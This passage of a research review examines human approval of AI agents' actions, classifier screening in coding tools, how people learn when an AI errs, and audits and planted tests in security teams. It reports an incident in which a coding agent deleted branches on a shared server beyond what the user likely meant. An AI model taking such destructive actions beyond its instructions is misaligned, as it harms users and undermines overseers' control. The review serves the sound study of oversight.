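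The rules did little because people mostly did not decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The second group's results are harder to explain by fatigue alone. Seven of its ten requests were for actions nobody had asked for, yet people approved them slightly more often than the group that had to judge all 18.

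Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Yan counted phoning the airport to confirm a flight as going too far, but most people were happy for the assistant to do it. Eighteen actions are also too few to produce the fatigue of a working day, and Yan recruited some of the third group separately, after the random assignment. Still, cutting the number of requests was not enough to make people stricter.

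The content of the request may matter more. Suppose a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send "report.csv" to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, but the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed requests like this to 80 volunteers. Each volunteer made 12 decisions using one of four displays, and half of the requests were unsafe.

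| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

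The best display more than halved the unsafe approvals, although reviewers also refused a few more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The extra benefit of stating the consequence is uncertain. The adjusted difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points in its favor, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. With only 20 people per display, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

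A more informative request also takes twice as long to judge as a short description. At 33 seconds each, 100 requests would take 55 minutes, which few developers would tolerate for long. Ten would take less than six minutes, so more informative requests are realistic only if developers receive them much less often.

### Approving a plan

A developer can also approve the agent's plan instead of each step. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of the coding agent Devin, which asks the developer to approve a plan and later the finished code. Claude Code can present plans too, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of individual permission requests.

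That contrast is weaker evidence of careful checking than it looks. If 99 in 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 99% of all requests, so a 97% approval rate doesn't prove that anyone has stopped reading. People may also reject a safe plan because they want the work done differently. The 39% is some evidence that people engage with plans rather than approve them by reflex, but not that they would notice a danger in one.

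Some dangers appear only when the agent carries out the plan. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent deleted branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. A plan that repeated the user's words would have looked fine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. Plan approval is therefore safer when something also checks the agent's steps against the plan.

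*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than newcomers but also interrupt the agent more. This is a shift from approving each action (being "in the loop") to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed (being "on the loop"). It works only for mistakes that unfold slowly enough for someone to notice and stop them.

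### Automatic screening, with a person for the rest

Screening removes most of the approval requests. Anthropic says the earlier version of auto mode let two kinds of action go ahead without review: those that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project, which a developer can undo. A classifier judged the rest in two stages. A fast check erred on the side of blocking and stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions. A slower check then reconsidered everything the first had blocked. This reduced the share of ordinary actions stopped to 0.4%, but raised the share of real mistakes that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

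When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval. The user therefore sees cases in which the classifier repeatedly blocks the agent, which are not necessarily the most harmful ones. If the classifier wrongly allows an action, the user gets no approval request.

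In a fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Asking for approval after showing such a prediction may take up people's time without adding much of a check, which is a reason not to ask them about everything the AI is sure of. A fixed rule can still require approval for actions where a confident mistake would be disastrous.

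Users can help by giving precise instructions at the start. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers of Claude Code and two rival products, and found that they worked better with a clear statement of what the user had authorised. Anthropic similarly found that its classifier often misclassified vague instructions as consent. For example, naming the branches to delete takes a few seconds and could prevent an error that a tired reviewer would approve.

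The person who handles the remaining requests may get so few that they lose practice, as Bainbridge warned. Planted test cases can show whether they still check. Making the worst actions harder to approve also helps. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves. This puts the extra work on the person who wants to go ahead, whereas in the experiment by Beck and colleagues it fell on people who objected.

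## How people learn from experience when an AI is likely to be wrong

People who use the same AI every day can in principle learn from its successes and failures which of its answers to doubt. In experiments, people learn this, sometimes within minutes, as long as they find out the right answer after each case. People who review security alerts often don't find out the right answer, and without it they may keep following an AI that is always wrong.

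### Learning to read an AI's confidence

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence. The study recruited 200 adults online for a session that typically took nine minutes. In each of 50 rounds, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most numerous and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right, found out immediately, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

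Watching the dots was no help, because there were equally many of each colour. Participants could succeed only by working out how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy. The AI was right half of the time, so trusting it always or never would score about 50%, while someone who read its confidence perfectly would score 97%. Li and Steyvers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of AI:

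| AI's confidence | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, first ten rounds | Participants' accuracy, last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

All four groups improved. Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first. In the last ten rounds, they accepted only 19% of its wrong answers and still accepted 92% of its right ones. In effect, they had learned that this AI was probably wrong when it said it was 50% sure.

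This is encouraging because language models tend to be overconfident. Li and Steyvers point out that if people can make this correction themselves, designers could worry less about calibration. But the experiment made learning unusually easy. The AI was wrong half the time, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. If a filter is wrong about 2% of the alerts it clears, a reviewer would need the true answers to 1,250 of them to see 25 errors. The AI's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and experience can't make up for a score that ranks cases badly.

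The reversed AI was much harder to learn. Its high confidence signaled error, and participants began below 50% because they took that confidence at face value. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they scored 60% or less over the last 20 rounds. In the reversed group, 44% were non-learners, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

Attackers can produce a small-scale version of a completely reversed AI. A filter can label a well-disguised malicious file as safe with more confidence than it has in many genuine files. That high confidence will mislead an analyst who has learned from ordinary files to trust it.

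### How one outcome changes the next judgement

Li and Steyvers fitted a mathematical model to participants' choices. If the AI states confidence c, the person thinks it is right with probability v, where

logit(v) = b + w · logit(c)

and logit(x) means the log-odds, ln(x / (1 − x)). The number b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how much weight they give to its stated confidence. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes the AI at its word. Someone with w = 0 ignores its confidence, and someone with a negative w treats high confidence as a bad sign.

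After each round the person finds out whether the AI was right (g = 1) or wrong (g = 0). The prediction error is g − v, the difference between what happened and what the person expected. Both numbers then move in proportion to it:

- new b = b + α(g − v)
- new w = w + α(g − v) · logit(c)

The learning rate α determines how much one outcome changes a person's expectations. This way of updating is a version of the Rescorla–Wagner rule, which psychologists first developed to describe Pavlovian conditioning.

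According to the fitted model, participants began on average with baseline trust b = 0.6 and a weight on confidence of w = 0.69, so they thought an answer given at 90% confidence was about 89% likely to be right. If the learning rate is 0.18 and the AI makes an error at 90% confidence, the prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Baseline trust then falls by 0.18 × 0.89, or about 0.16. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the weight on confidence falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.20, or about 0.35.

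If the AI is wrong at 50% confidence instead, the prediction error is smaller because the person had given it only a 65% chance of being right. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so w does not change. The table shows the results, with a correct answer for comparison.

| | Before | After an error at 90% | After an error at 50% | After a right answer at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
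| w | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Perceived accuracy of 90% answers | 89% | 76% | 88% | 90% |
| Perceived accuracy of 50% answers | 65% | 61% | 62% | 65% |
| Perceived accuracy of 10% answers | 29% | 43% | 26% | 27% |

A confident error damages trust more than an unconfident one because it is more surprising and because it leads the person to give less weight to the AI's confidence. In this model, giving confidence less weight also makes the AI's low-confidence answers seem more believable than before.

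The example shows the direction of these changes better than their size, because 0.18 is only the value on which Li and Steyvers centred their assumptions before they fitted the model. The fitted rates differed between b and w, between groups, and between right and wrong answers. In the overconfident group, an error changed baseline trust quickly (a rate of 0.46) but hardly changed the weight on confidence (0.05). With those rates, an error at 90% confidence would lower the perceived accuracy of 90% answers to 82%, and an error at 50% would lower it to 86%. The gap between those two results is much smaller than in the example.

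In the model, the average w of the non-learners in the reversed group fell from a positive value to about zero, while the learners' average reached −2.15. So the non-learners stopped believing the AI's confidence but never began to interpret it in reverse. Their learning rate for w after an AI error was 0.015, compared with 0.50 for the learners. These rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it, since people who learned to interpret the confidence in reverse must have changed w quickly.

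On average, the model's predictions matched participants' choices in 75% of rounds. However, the participants had no way to judge an answer for themselves, so the model leaves out independent checks, which matter in security. An analyst may be able to open the email or phone the supplier instead of relying only on the AI's confidence.

### When reported beliefs don't change

In the model, every outcome shifts a person's belief at least slightly. People's reported beliefs seem to change much less smoothly. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) studied 240 American adults who worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks of ten rounds each. The assistant was right 30% of the time at spotting grammar errors, 60% at planning a day trip, and 90% at answering questions about pictures. In each round, participants either gave their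 own answer or used the assistant's. They then saw the right answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability in light of evidence. Suppose you think the assistant is right 70% of the time, and you hold this belief as firmly as if you had seen it answer 7 of 10 questions correctly. After one more error, it has 7 right answers out of 11, so your estimate should fall to 64%. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction but by about half as much as they should have, which in this example would mean stopping at 67%.

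Participants also carried beliefs about the assistant's accuracy from one task to the next. Those whose estimate was ten percentage points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as a departure from rationality, which seems too strict. If you know nothing about how an assistant performs on a new task, its record on other tasks is reasonable evidence. But here that record was misleading because the assistant's accuracy differed so much between tasks.

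An average rate of one half could mean that people always update half as much as they should, or that they usually don't update and occasionally update a lot. In August, *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that participants' estimates did not change in 67.3% of rounds. Estimates moved 0.49 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes across all rounds, but 0.95 times as far in the rounds where they changed.

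Keeping only the rounds in which someone changed their estimate is bound to make the average response look stronger, so a strong average in those rounds doesn't show that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn. An unchanged estimate also doesn't prove that someone has learned nothing. A person whose belief slips from 70% to 68% may leave the slider at 70 because the change isn't worth reporting.

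Some participants never changed an estimate within any of the three tasks, even though their estimates were 29.5 percentage points away from the assistant's true accuracy at both the start and the end. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because it would only hide small corrections. Other participants reduced the gap from 30.5 points to 21.1. Both groups saw about equally surprising outcomes, so the people who never changed did not lack evidence. However, the estimates are only what participants reported, and they may differ from what participants privately believed.

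Telling SOC analysts about an AI's mistakes may not be enough to change what they expect from it. In the experiment, participants were more likely to change their estimates when an outcome was further from what they had expected, and they changed them more often in the first three rounds of a task than in later ones.

### What happens without feedback

All these participants learned the truth after every round. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't get this feedback. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if it shrank to the same size. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes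 each, and could change their answers.

The researchers assigned the adviser an answer to argue for as persuasively as possible. In the first four conversations, that answer was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the main measure was how often participants switched to its answer.

The four experiments differed in several ways:

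- **Experiment 1** (123 students) used GPT-4.5 as the adviser and told participants the right answer after each conversation. The last question was one on which the participant had little confidence, and the adviser was right about it half of the time.
- **Experiment 2** (128 students) was the same but gave no right answers.
- **Experiment 3** (420 students) randomly assigned people to receive the right answers or not. It also replaced the conversation with a one-line hint for about half of them. The last question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer.
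- **Experiment 4** (386 adults recruited online) compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone who received advice also received the right answers, and the adviser was right about the last question half of the time.

This is how often participants adopted the adviser's answer to the last question:

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half of the time | Always wrong before |
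|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI conversation | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI conversation | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI conversation | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human conversation | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

With feedback, people followed an adviser with a good record far more often than one with a bad record, but without feedback, the record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38% and 48% in Experiment 3, which favored the worse adviser, could easily be chance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment with AI recommendations and no feedback, also found no overall learning over time.

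Feedback protected people from an adviser that had always been wrong, but it seems to have left them more exposed when a reliable adviser made its first mistake. In Experiment 3, the adviser's answer to the last question was always wrong. When the adviser had been right four times before and participants knew it, 67% gave up a correct answer that they had been very sure of, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback.

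These participants had learned how often the adviser was right, but not when it was likely to be wrong. In the dots experiment, the AI's confidence gave people a clue about each answer. These participants had only the adviser's overall record, and four successes in a row were a good reason to trust the fifth answer. Reviewers who check an accurate AI are in much the same position, because they mostly see it being right, which doesn't help them find the exceptions.

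Even with feedback, people learned less than they should have. In Experiment 1, participants who had just seen an adviser fail four times out of four still followed it 61% of the time on a question they were unsure about. They rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but with little idea of the answer themselves, many followed it anyway. Participants also couldn't tell whether it was making honest mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

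In Experiment 2, participants who rejected wrong advice got no confirmation that they were right. When participants disagreed with the adviser in the first four conversations, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% if it was always wrong, so they evidently noticed that some of the false arguments were weak. But on the last question they followed both advisers about equally often. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may need outside confirmation before they conclude that an adviser is unreliable. If so, an analyst could correctly overrule an AI many times without trusting it any less afterward.

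### People compared with AI as advisers

In Experiment 4, participants ended up agreeing with the AI in 83% of all conversations and with human advisers in 65%. This gap was present from the first disagreement, before either adviser had a track record. Jones and colleagues found that people generally trusted the AI highly from the start and lost trust when they saw errors, rather than building it up from successes.

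A good record also helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. People may expect software to be more consistent than a person, which would make its past record better evidence about its next answer. The quality of the arguments is at least as likely an explanation. The human advisers had to defend assigned answers on subjects they often knew little about. Even when they were arguing for the truth, 35% of their conversations contained false statements, compared with about 5% of GPT-5's. One claimed that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. Even if feedback showed that this adviser's answer was right, the bad explanation could still make people doubt the next one.

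The experiment therefore compared a fluent AI with amateurs, and it does not show that SOC analysts would trust an AI more than an experienced colleague. Participants weren't told what kind of adviser they had, although 94% of those who talked to the AI guessed correctly.

The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, mostly women, with an average age of about 21. Experiment 4 used a broader group but had no condition without feedback, so the most worrying result, which came from that condition, is based entirely on students. None of the experiments paid people for correct answers. Each participant had only five short conversations, and the adviser argued for whatever it had been assigned, whereas a real system's mistakes are usually unintentional. An analyst with a professional interest in the answer would probably resist bad advice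 more, but may still never find out which advice was bad.

### Why security reviewers often don't find out

Jones and colleagues say that people seldom get clear feedback on AI advice in ordinary life, because feedback may arrive late, depend on many things besides the advice, or never arrive. They were writing about topics like careers and personal finance, but the same reasons apply to a SOC.

If an analyst accepts the AI's verdict that an alert is harmless, usually nobody looks at the alert again. If the verdict was wrong, the organisation may not discover the break-in until weeks later, because the intruder has reason to stay hidden. By then the analyst has handled thousands of other alerts and may not remember this one. It may also be unclear which decision was to blame, since an intrusion often gets past several defences.

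*Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) shows how hard it is to learn from an outcome that follows a series of decisions. Its 26 participants commanded aircraft in a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence, and another recommended how many for attack. Participants made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. After a bad result, they often changed decisions that had little to do with it and tended to blame one adviser, not always the right one. The study was small and its participants were video game players, but they had a running score on the screen and got their final result within minutes. An analyst who hears about a breach weeks later has much less information to learn from.

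Security teams also get uneven feedback. Analysts discover false alarms all day because they investigate the AI's alerts, but they usually don't find out when it clears a real threat. In the earlier phishing example, the AI cleared 882 emails, 24 of which were threats, so 2.7% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong. Suppose only two of the 24 are ever discovered. Analysts who assume the AI was right unless they hear otherwise would put the error rate at about 0.2%, less than a tenth of the true figure. They could do everything Li and Steyvers' participants did and still misjudge the AI, because the outcomes they see aren't representative.

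Feedback can be scarce in the military too, as the long wait for an imagery review after the Minab strike showed.

An AI's mistakes are much easier to discover in some security work. A developer whose coding agent deletes the wrong files will often notice the same day, and an analyst can run a suspicious attachment on an isolated computer to see what it does. Mistakes are hardest to discover when the decision was to do nothing, since this leaves no obvious result to examine.

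Even timely answers may not be enough. In the three experiments for which Berger and colleagues had round-by-round data, people learned to side with the AI when it was the better judge, but only if they had informative signals. For example, a list of 20 missed threats can help an analyst decide which of the AI's verdicts to check if most of the threats came from newly registered domains. If the threats have nothing visible in common, the analyst learns only that the AI misses things.

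### Checking a random sample of dismissed cases

An organisation can create the missing feedback by having someone properly investigate a random sample of dismissed cases. That person shouldn't see the AI's verdict, since a wrong "harmless" verdict misled many analysts in Microsoft's trial. The team then needs to hear the results, including which cases the AI got wrong and what those cases looked like.

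The sample of cases that analysts recheck has to be random. If they recheck only the cases that seem odd, they will miss the errors in cases that look normal, and they won't be able to calculate how often the AI is wrong overall.

In the phishing example, a weekly sample of 50 cleared emails contains about 1.4 threats on average. A reviewer who catches 83% of these, as analysts working alone did in Microsoft's trial, finds about 1.1. At that rate, the team would need about 22 weeks to see 25 errors, which Li and Steyvers' participants saw in nine minutes. It therefore makes sense for analysts to pool their findings, since each would learn very slowly from their own audits alone.

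Even an audit that finds no errors leaves some uncertainty about the error rate. As a rule of thumb, if reviewers check n cases and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). A team that checks 300 dismissed alerts and finds no threats can conclude only that the rate of missed threats is probably below about 1%. If the AI dismisses 10,000 alerts a month, it could still be missing up to about 100 threats, and more if the reviewers overlooked some.

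The evidence that audits would improve analysts' judgement is indirect. The experiments by Jones and colleagues support the idea that people need to learn the right answers before they can adjust to an AI. But their participants were told the right answer to every case within minutes, while an audit gives analysts answers to only a small share of cases, most of which someone else handled. Audits are easier to justify as a way to measure the AI. A manager who learns that 2.7% of the AI's "harmless" verdicts are wrong can change the threshold, even if no analyst gets better at spotting the errors.

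### Planting threats in the queue

Airports make up for the lack of feedback by showing screeners fake threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, describe the system that most airports use. The software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught it, and the software records the result. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* points out that screeners would otherwise get little feedback of this kind because real threats are so rare.

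People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and this affects trained radiologists and airport screeners as well as students. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, extended research on this problem to cybersecurity and considered whether someone could cause it deliberately, attacking the human operator rather than the software.

Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and the students received no feedback on those displays. For half the students, one block had 50 planted displays scattered among 250 ordinary ones. Each planted display contained a T, and the students saw where it was after they answered. These students found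 more of the real Ts in this block than in a block without planted targets, and false alarms remained rare. For the other students, a batch of extra displays with feedback in the middle of the block worked about as well.

A third experiment, with 32 students and two kinds of target, tracked eye movements. Planted targets raised the share of real targets that students found from 68% to 76%. The students looked first at letters that resembled the target that had been planted most often, but they did not examine more letters before giving up.

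None of these students was checking an AI, and letters on a screen are much simpler than security alerts. In a SOC, an equivalent test would be a known phishing email shown with the AI's "harmless" verdict and a plausible explanation, much like the errors in Microsoft's trial. The software would reveal the test as soon as the analyst answered, so that nobody spent time investigating it or disconnected a working server.

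In a fourth experiment, Becker and colleagues found that planted items helped because they made targets seem more common, and not because of feedback alone. That should keep analysts looking for threats, but it isn't the same as learning where the AI fails. If one in ten "harmless" verdicts in the queue is a planted error, when the AI's real error rate is one in 40, analysts could come to distrust verdicts that are nearly always right. The students rarely raised false alarms, but it is clearer whether a letter is a T than whether a suspicious email is a threat. An organisation should therefore tell analysts which errors it planted and give them the real error rate from its audits.

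The planted items also have to look real. At one large European airport, the inserted threat lay at an odd angle to everything else in about one in six images. Riz à Porta and colleagues tested 83 professional screeners and found that this made the threat easier to spot. They estimated that without such images, the airport's miss rate would have been 12.8% instead of 11.7%. The flaw therefore makes screeners look slightly better than they are, but the test is still useful. A SOC could have the same problem if its planted emails all used outdated logos.

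A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of how well one person detects them. An analyst who catches 17 of 20 scores 85%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62% to 97%. This matters if managers use the results to grade individuals. Becker and colleagues report that airport screeners have to take remedial training if their monthly results fall below a set standard. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining many results per person and using a large, representative collection of threats.

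The most serious limitation of planted items is that they help only with threats that resemble them. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues asked 160 students to look for both Ts and Os. The more often a letter appeared in the planted displays, the better students became at finding it in the real ones. When all the planted targets were the same letter, students got no better at finding the other. A SOC that plants only familiar phishing emails should therefore expect little improvement on new attacks, which its AI is most likely to miss. A random audit may find a new kind of attack, and the team can then plant copies of it.

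## Which displays, explanations and procedures improve reliance

People can take weeks to learn anything about an AI from audits and planted errors, so designers also try to help with each decision. They can show how confident the AI is, explain its answer, tell people beforehand where it fails, or make people decide before they see its answer. Most of these measures change how often people agree with the AI, but far fewer make people better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

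### Agreement and discrimination

Suppose analysts follow 90% of an AI's right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. After a stern warning, those rates fall to 75% and 45%. Over-reliance has fallen by 15 percentage points, but under-reliance has risen by the same amount. The analysts have become more suspicious of the AI's verdicts in general, but no better at spotting its errors.

An intervention that helps people catch more AI errors but also leads them to wrongly override the AI more often can still be worthwhile when an AI error does far more harm than a wrong override. But a study has to report both rates to show whether people became more discerning or just more sceptical.

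*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports both. In the study, 400 online workers attempted two hard questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. They answered, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that it was right about half the time. One group saw the advice alone. The other groups saw it with a disclaimer that it should be verified, with highlighting on words the model had been unsure of, or as an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers only cases in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

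| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% | 21 |

All three changes made people follow less wrong advice, but highlighting also made them follow less right advice, by almost as much. The disclaimer most improved people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and only its improvement was statistically significant (p = 0.04). That is weak evidence, because Bo and colleagues made 12 such comparisons across two tasks and no other was significant. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

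The drop in agreement was clear in the second task, guessing how many beans were in a jar. When the advice left out the final calculation, the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, and the share who moved towards unhelpful advice fell from 85% to 57%. Many people apparently didn't bother to do that calculation themselves.

### Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

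A confidence score should tell people which answers to check. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Predictions* with 272 people, who judged from census data whether a person earned more than $80,000. Most had help from an AI that was right on 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers picked the AI's eight errors so that four had low confidence scores and four had misleadingly high ones.

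The table shows how each extra piece of information changed the odds that people followed the AI, compared with showing them only its answer. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled.

| Extra information | AI right | AI wrong, low score | AI wrong, high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI is right 80% of the time" | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Its confidence in this answer | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Its accuracy for similar people | 2.2 | 0.55 | 1.9 |

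Confidence scores helped people follow right answers and resist errors that came with a low score, but made them much more likely to follow errors that came with a high score. For example, someone who would have followed 60% of the wrong answers without a score would follow about 48% of those with a low score and 81% of those with a high one. Whether showing scores helps therefore depends on how many of the AI's errors come with high scores. In security, unfamiliar attacks and deliberately disguised ones can both produce such errors.

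In this mixture, showing the AI's confidence helped modestly. People who saw only the answer got 79.0% of cases right, and people who also saw the confidence got 82.5%, slightly better than the AI's own 80%. They also learned the right answer after each case, so they could work out how to read the confidence scores, much as people did in the experiment with coloured dots.

People may also make poor use of an informative score. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 20 people solved visual pattern puzzles while seeing the probability that an AI gave to each option. The AI was right on six puzzles out of ten. Participants chose its answer in 75.8% of the cases where it was right, and found the correct answer in 37.5% of the cases where it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 60.5%, about the same as the AI's.

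The researchers then tried a simple rule on the same responses. The rule accepted the AI's answer when the AI's top probability was well ahead of its second, and otherwise kept the person's answer. This raised accuracy to 69.5%. The rule was slightly worse than people at correcting errors (31.2%) but followed 95% of the right answers. It might do less well on new puzzles, but the result suggests that the scores contained useful information that people ignored. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) likewise found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer.

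*Is That Clear?* (2026) cites an experiment in which people relied less on a language model's answers when it expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."). That result alone doesn't show that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from several experiments that only some kinds of uncertainty information help.

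The highlighting in the LSAT experiment showed the wrong kind of uncertainty. It marked words to which the model had given a low probability, but a word can have a low probability just because a synonym would fit as well, and a false claim can consist entirely of high-probability words. The highlighting made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful, without clearly helping them find its mistakes.

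People can also become more accurate without getting better at telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a 2022 study in which overstating an AI's confidence made people more accurate. If the AI is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will improve their accuracy, including a misleading display.

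### Explanations that are cheap to check

The original hope was that when an AI gave a wrong answer, its explanation would be visibly bad. Experiments up to about 2021 mostly did not support this. According to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), explanations tended to make people accept more of an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, even when human experts had written the explanations.

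Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. A simple version of the idea uses four quantities:

- e, how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong
- L, what accepting a wrong answer would cost them
- s, the effort of doing the task unaided
- v, the effort of checking the answer with the help of the explanation

Accepting the AI's answer unchecked has an expected loss of eL, where e is the analyst's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong and L is the loss if it is. Checking is worthwhile only if the effort of verifying the explanation (v) or of investigating from scratch (s) is less than eL. An explanation therefore prompts a check only when v is below both s and eL. Suppose an analyst thinks the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and a mistake would add an hour of work. Then eL is three minutes, so if a full investigation takes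 ten minutes, the analyst will accept the verdict. An explanation that takes eight minutes to verify won't change that decision, but one that takes a minute makes checking worthwhile.

An explanation can also lower e without lowering v. A fluent paragraph may make the AI seem competent but take as long to verify as the investigation itself. The analyst then has even less reason to check, and can be misled while behaving sensibly.

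Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the true exit of a maze from four options. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted its proposed path, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no detectable difference in small and medium mazes, which people could solve without much help. In the largest mazes it reduced over-reliance, and accuracy also rose, so people were not just rejecting more suggestions.

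Written directions ("left, left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them through the maze took too much work. Another display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. However, that display needs software that can recognise the illegal step, and such software could simply reject the answer. Raising the reward for a correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced over-reliance, which is consistent with the effort argument.

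Cohen and colleagues found that the same kind of explanation can work in one task and fail in another. They gave groups of 20 people an AI that was right 60% of the time. They counted an error as corrected only if people rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one.

| Task and display | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |
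| Visual puzzles: AI's explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| LSAT: human expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| LSAT: AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

On the LSAT, the AI's explanations improved both rates, and people reached 72.5% accuracy, well above the AI alone. In the puzzles, the explanations seem to have made people agree with the AI more and correct it less, although the differences between displays could be due to chance. Explanations probably worked better on the LSAT because it is easier to check an argument against a text than to match a verbal description to a visual pattern. The two tasks also used different AI models, so the quality of the explanations may have differed.

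In a separate puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues showed 27 people the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Seeing the answer raised people's accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation then barely changed their accuracy (48.8%) but made them more confident.

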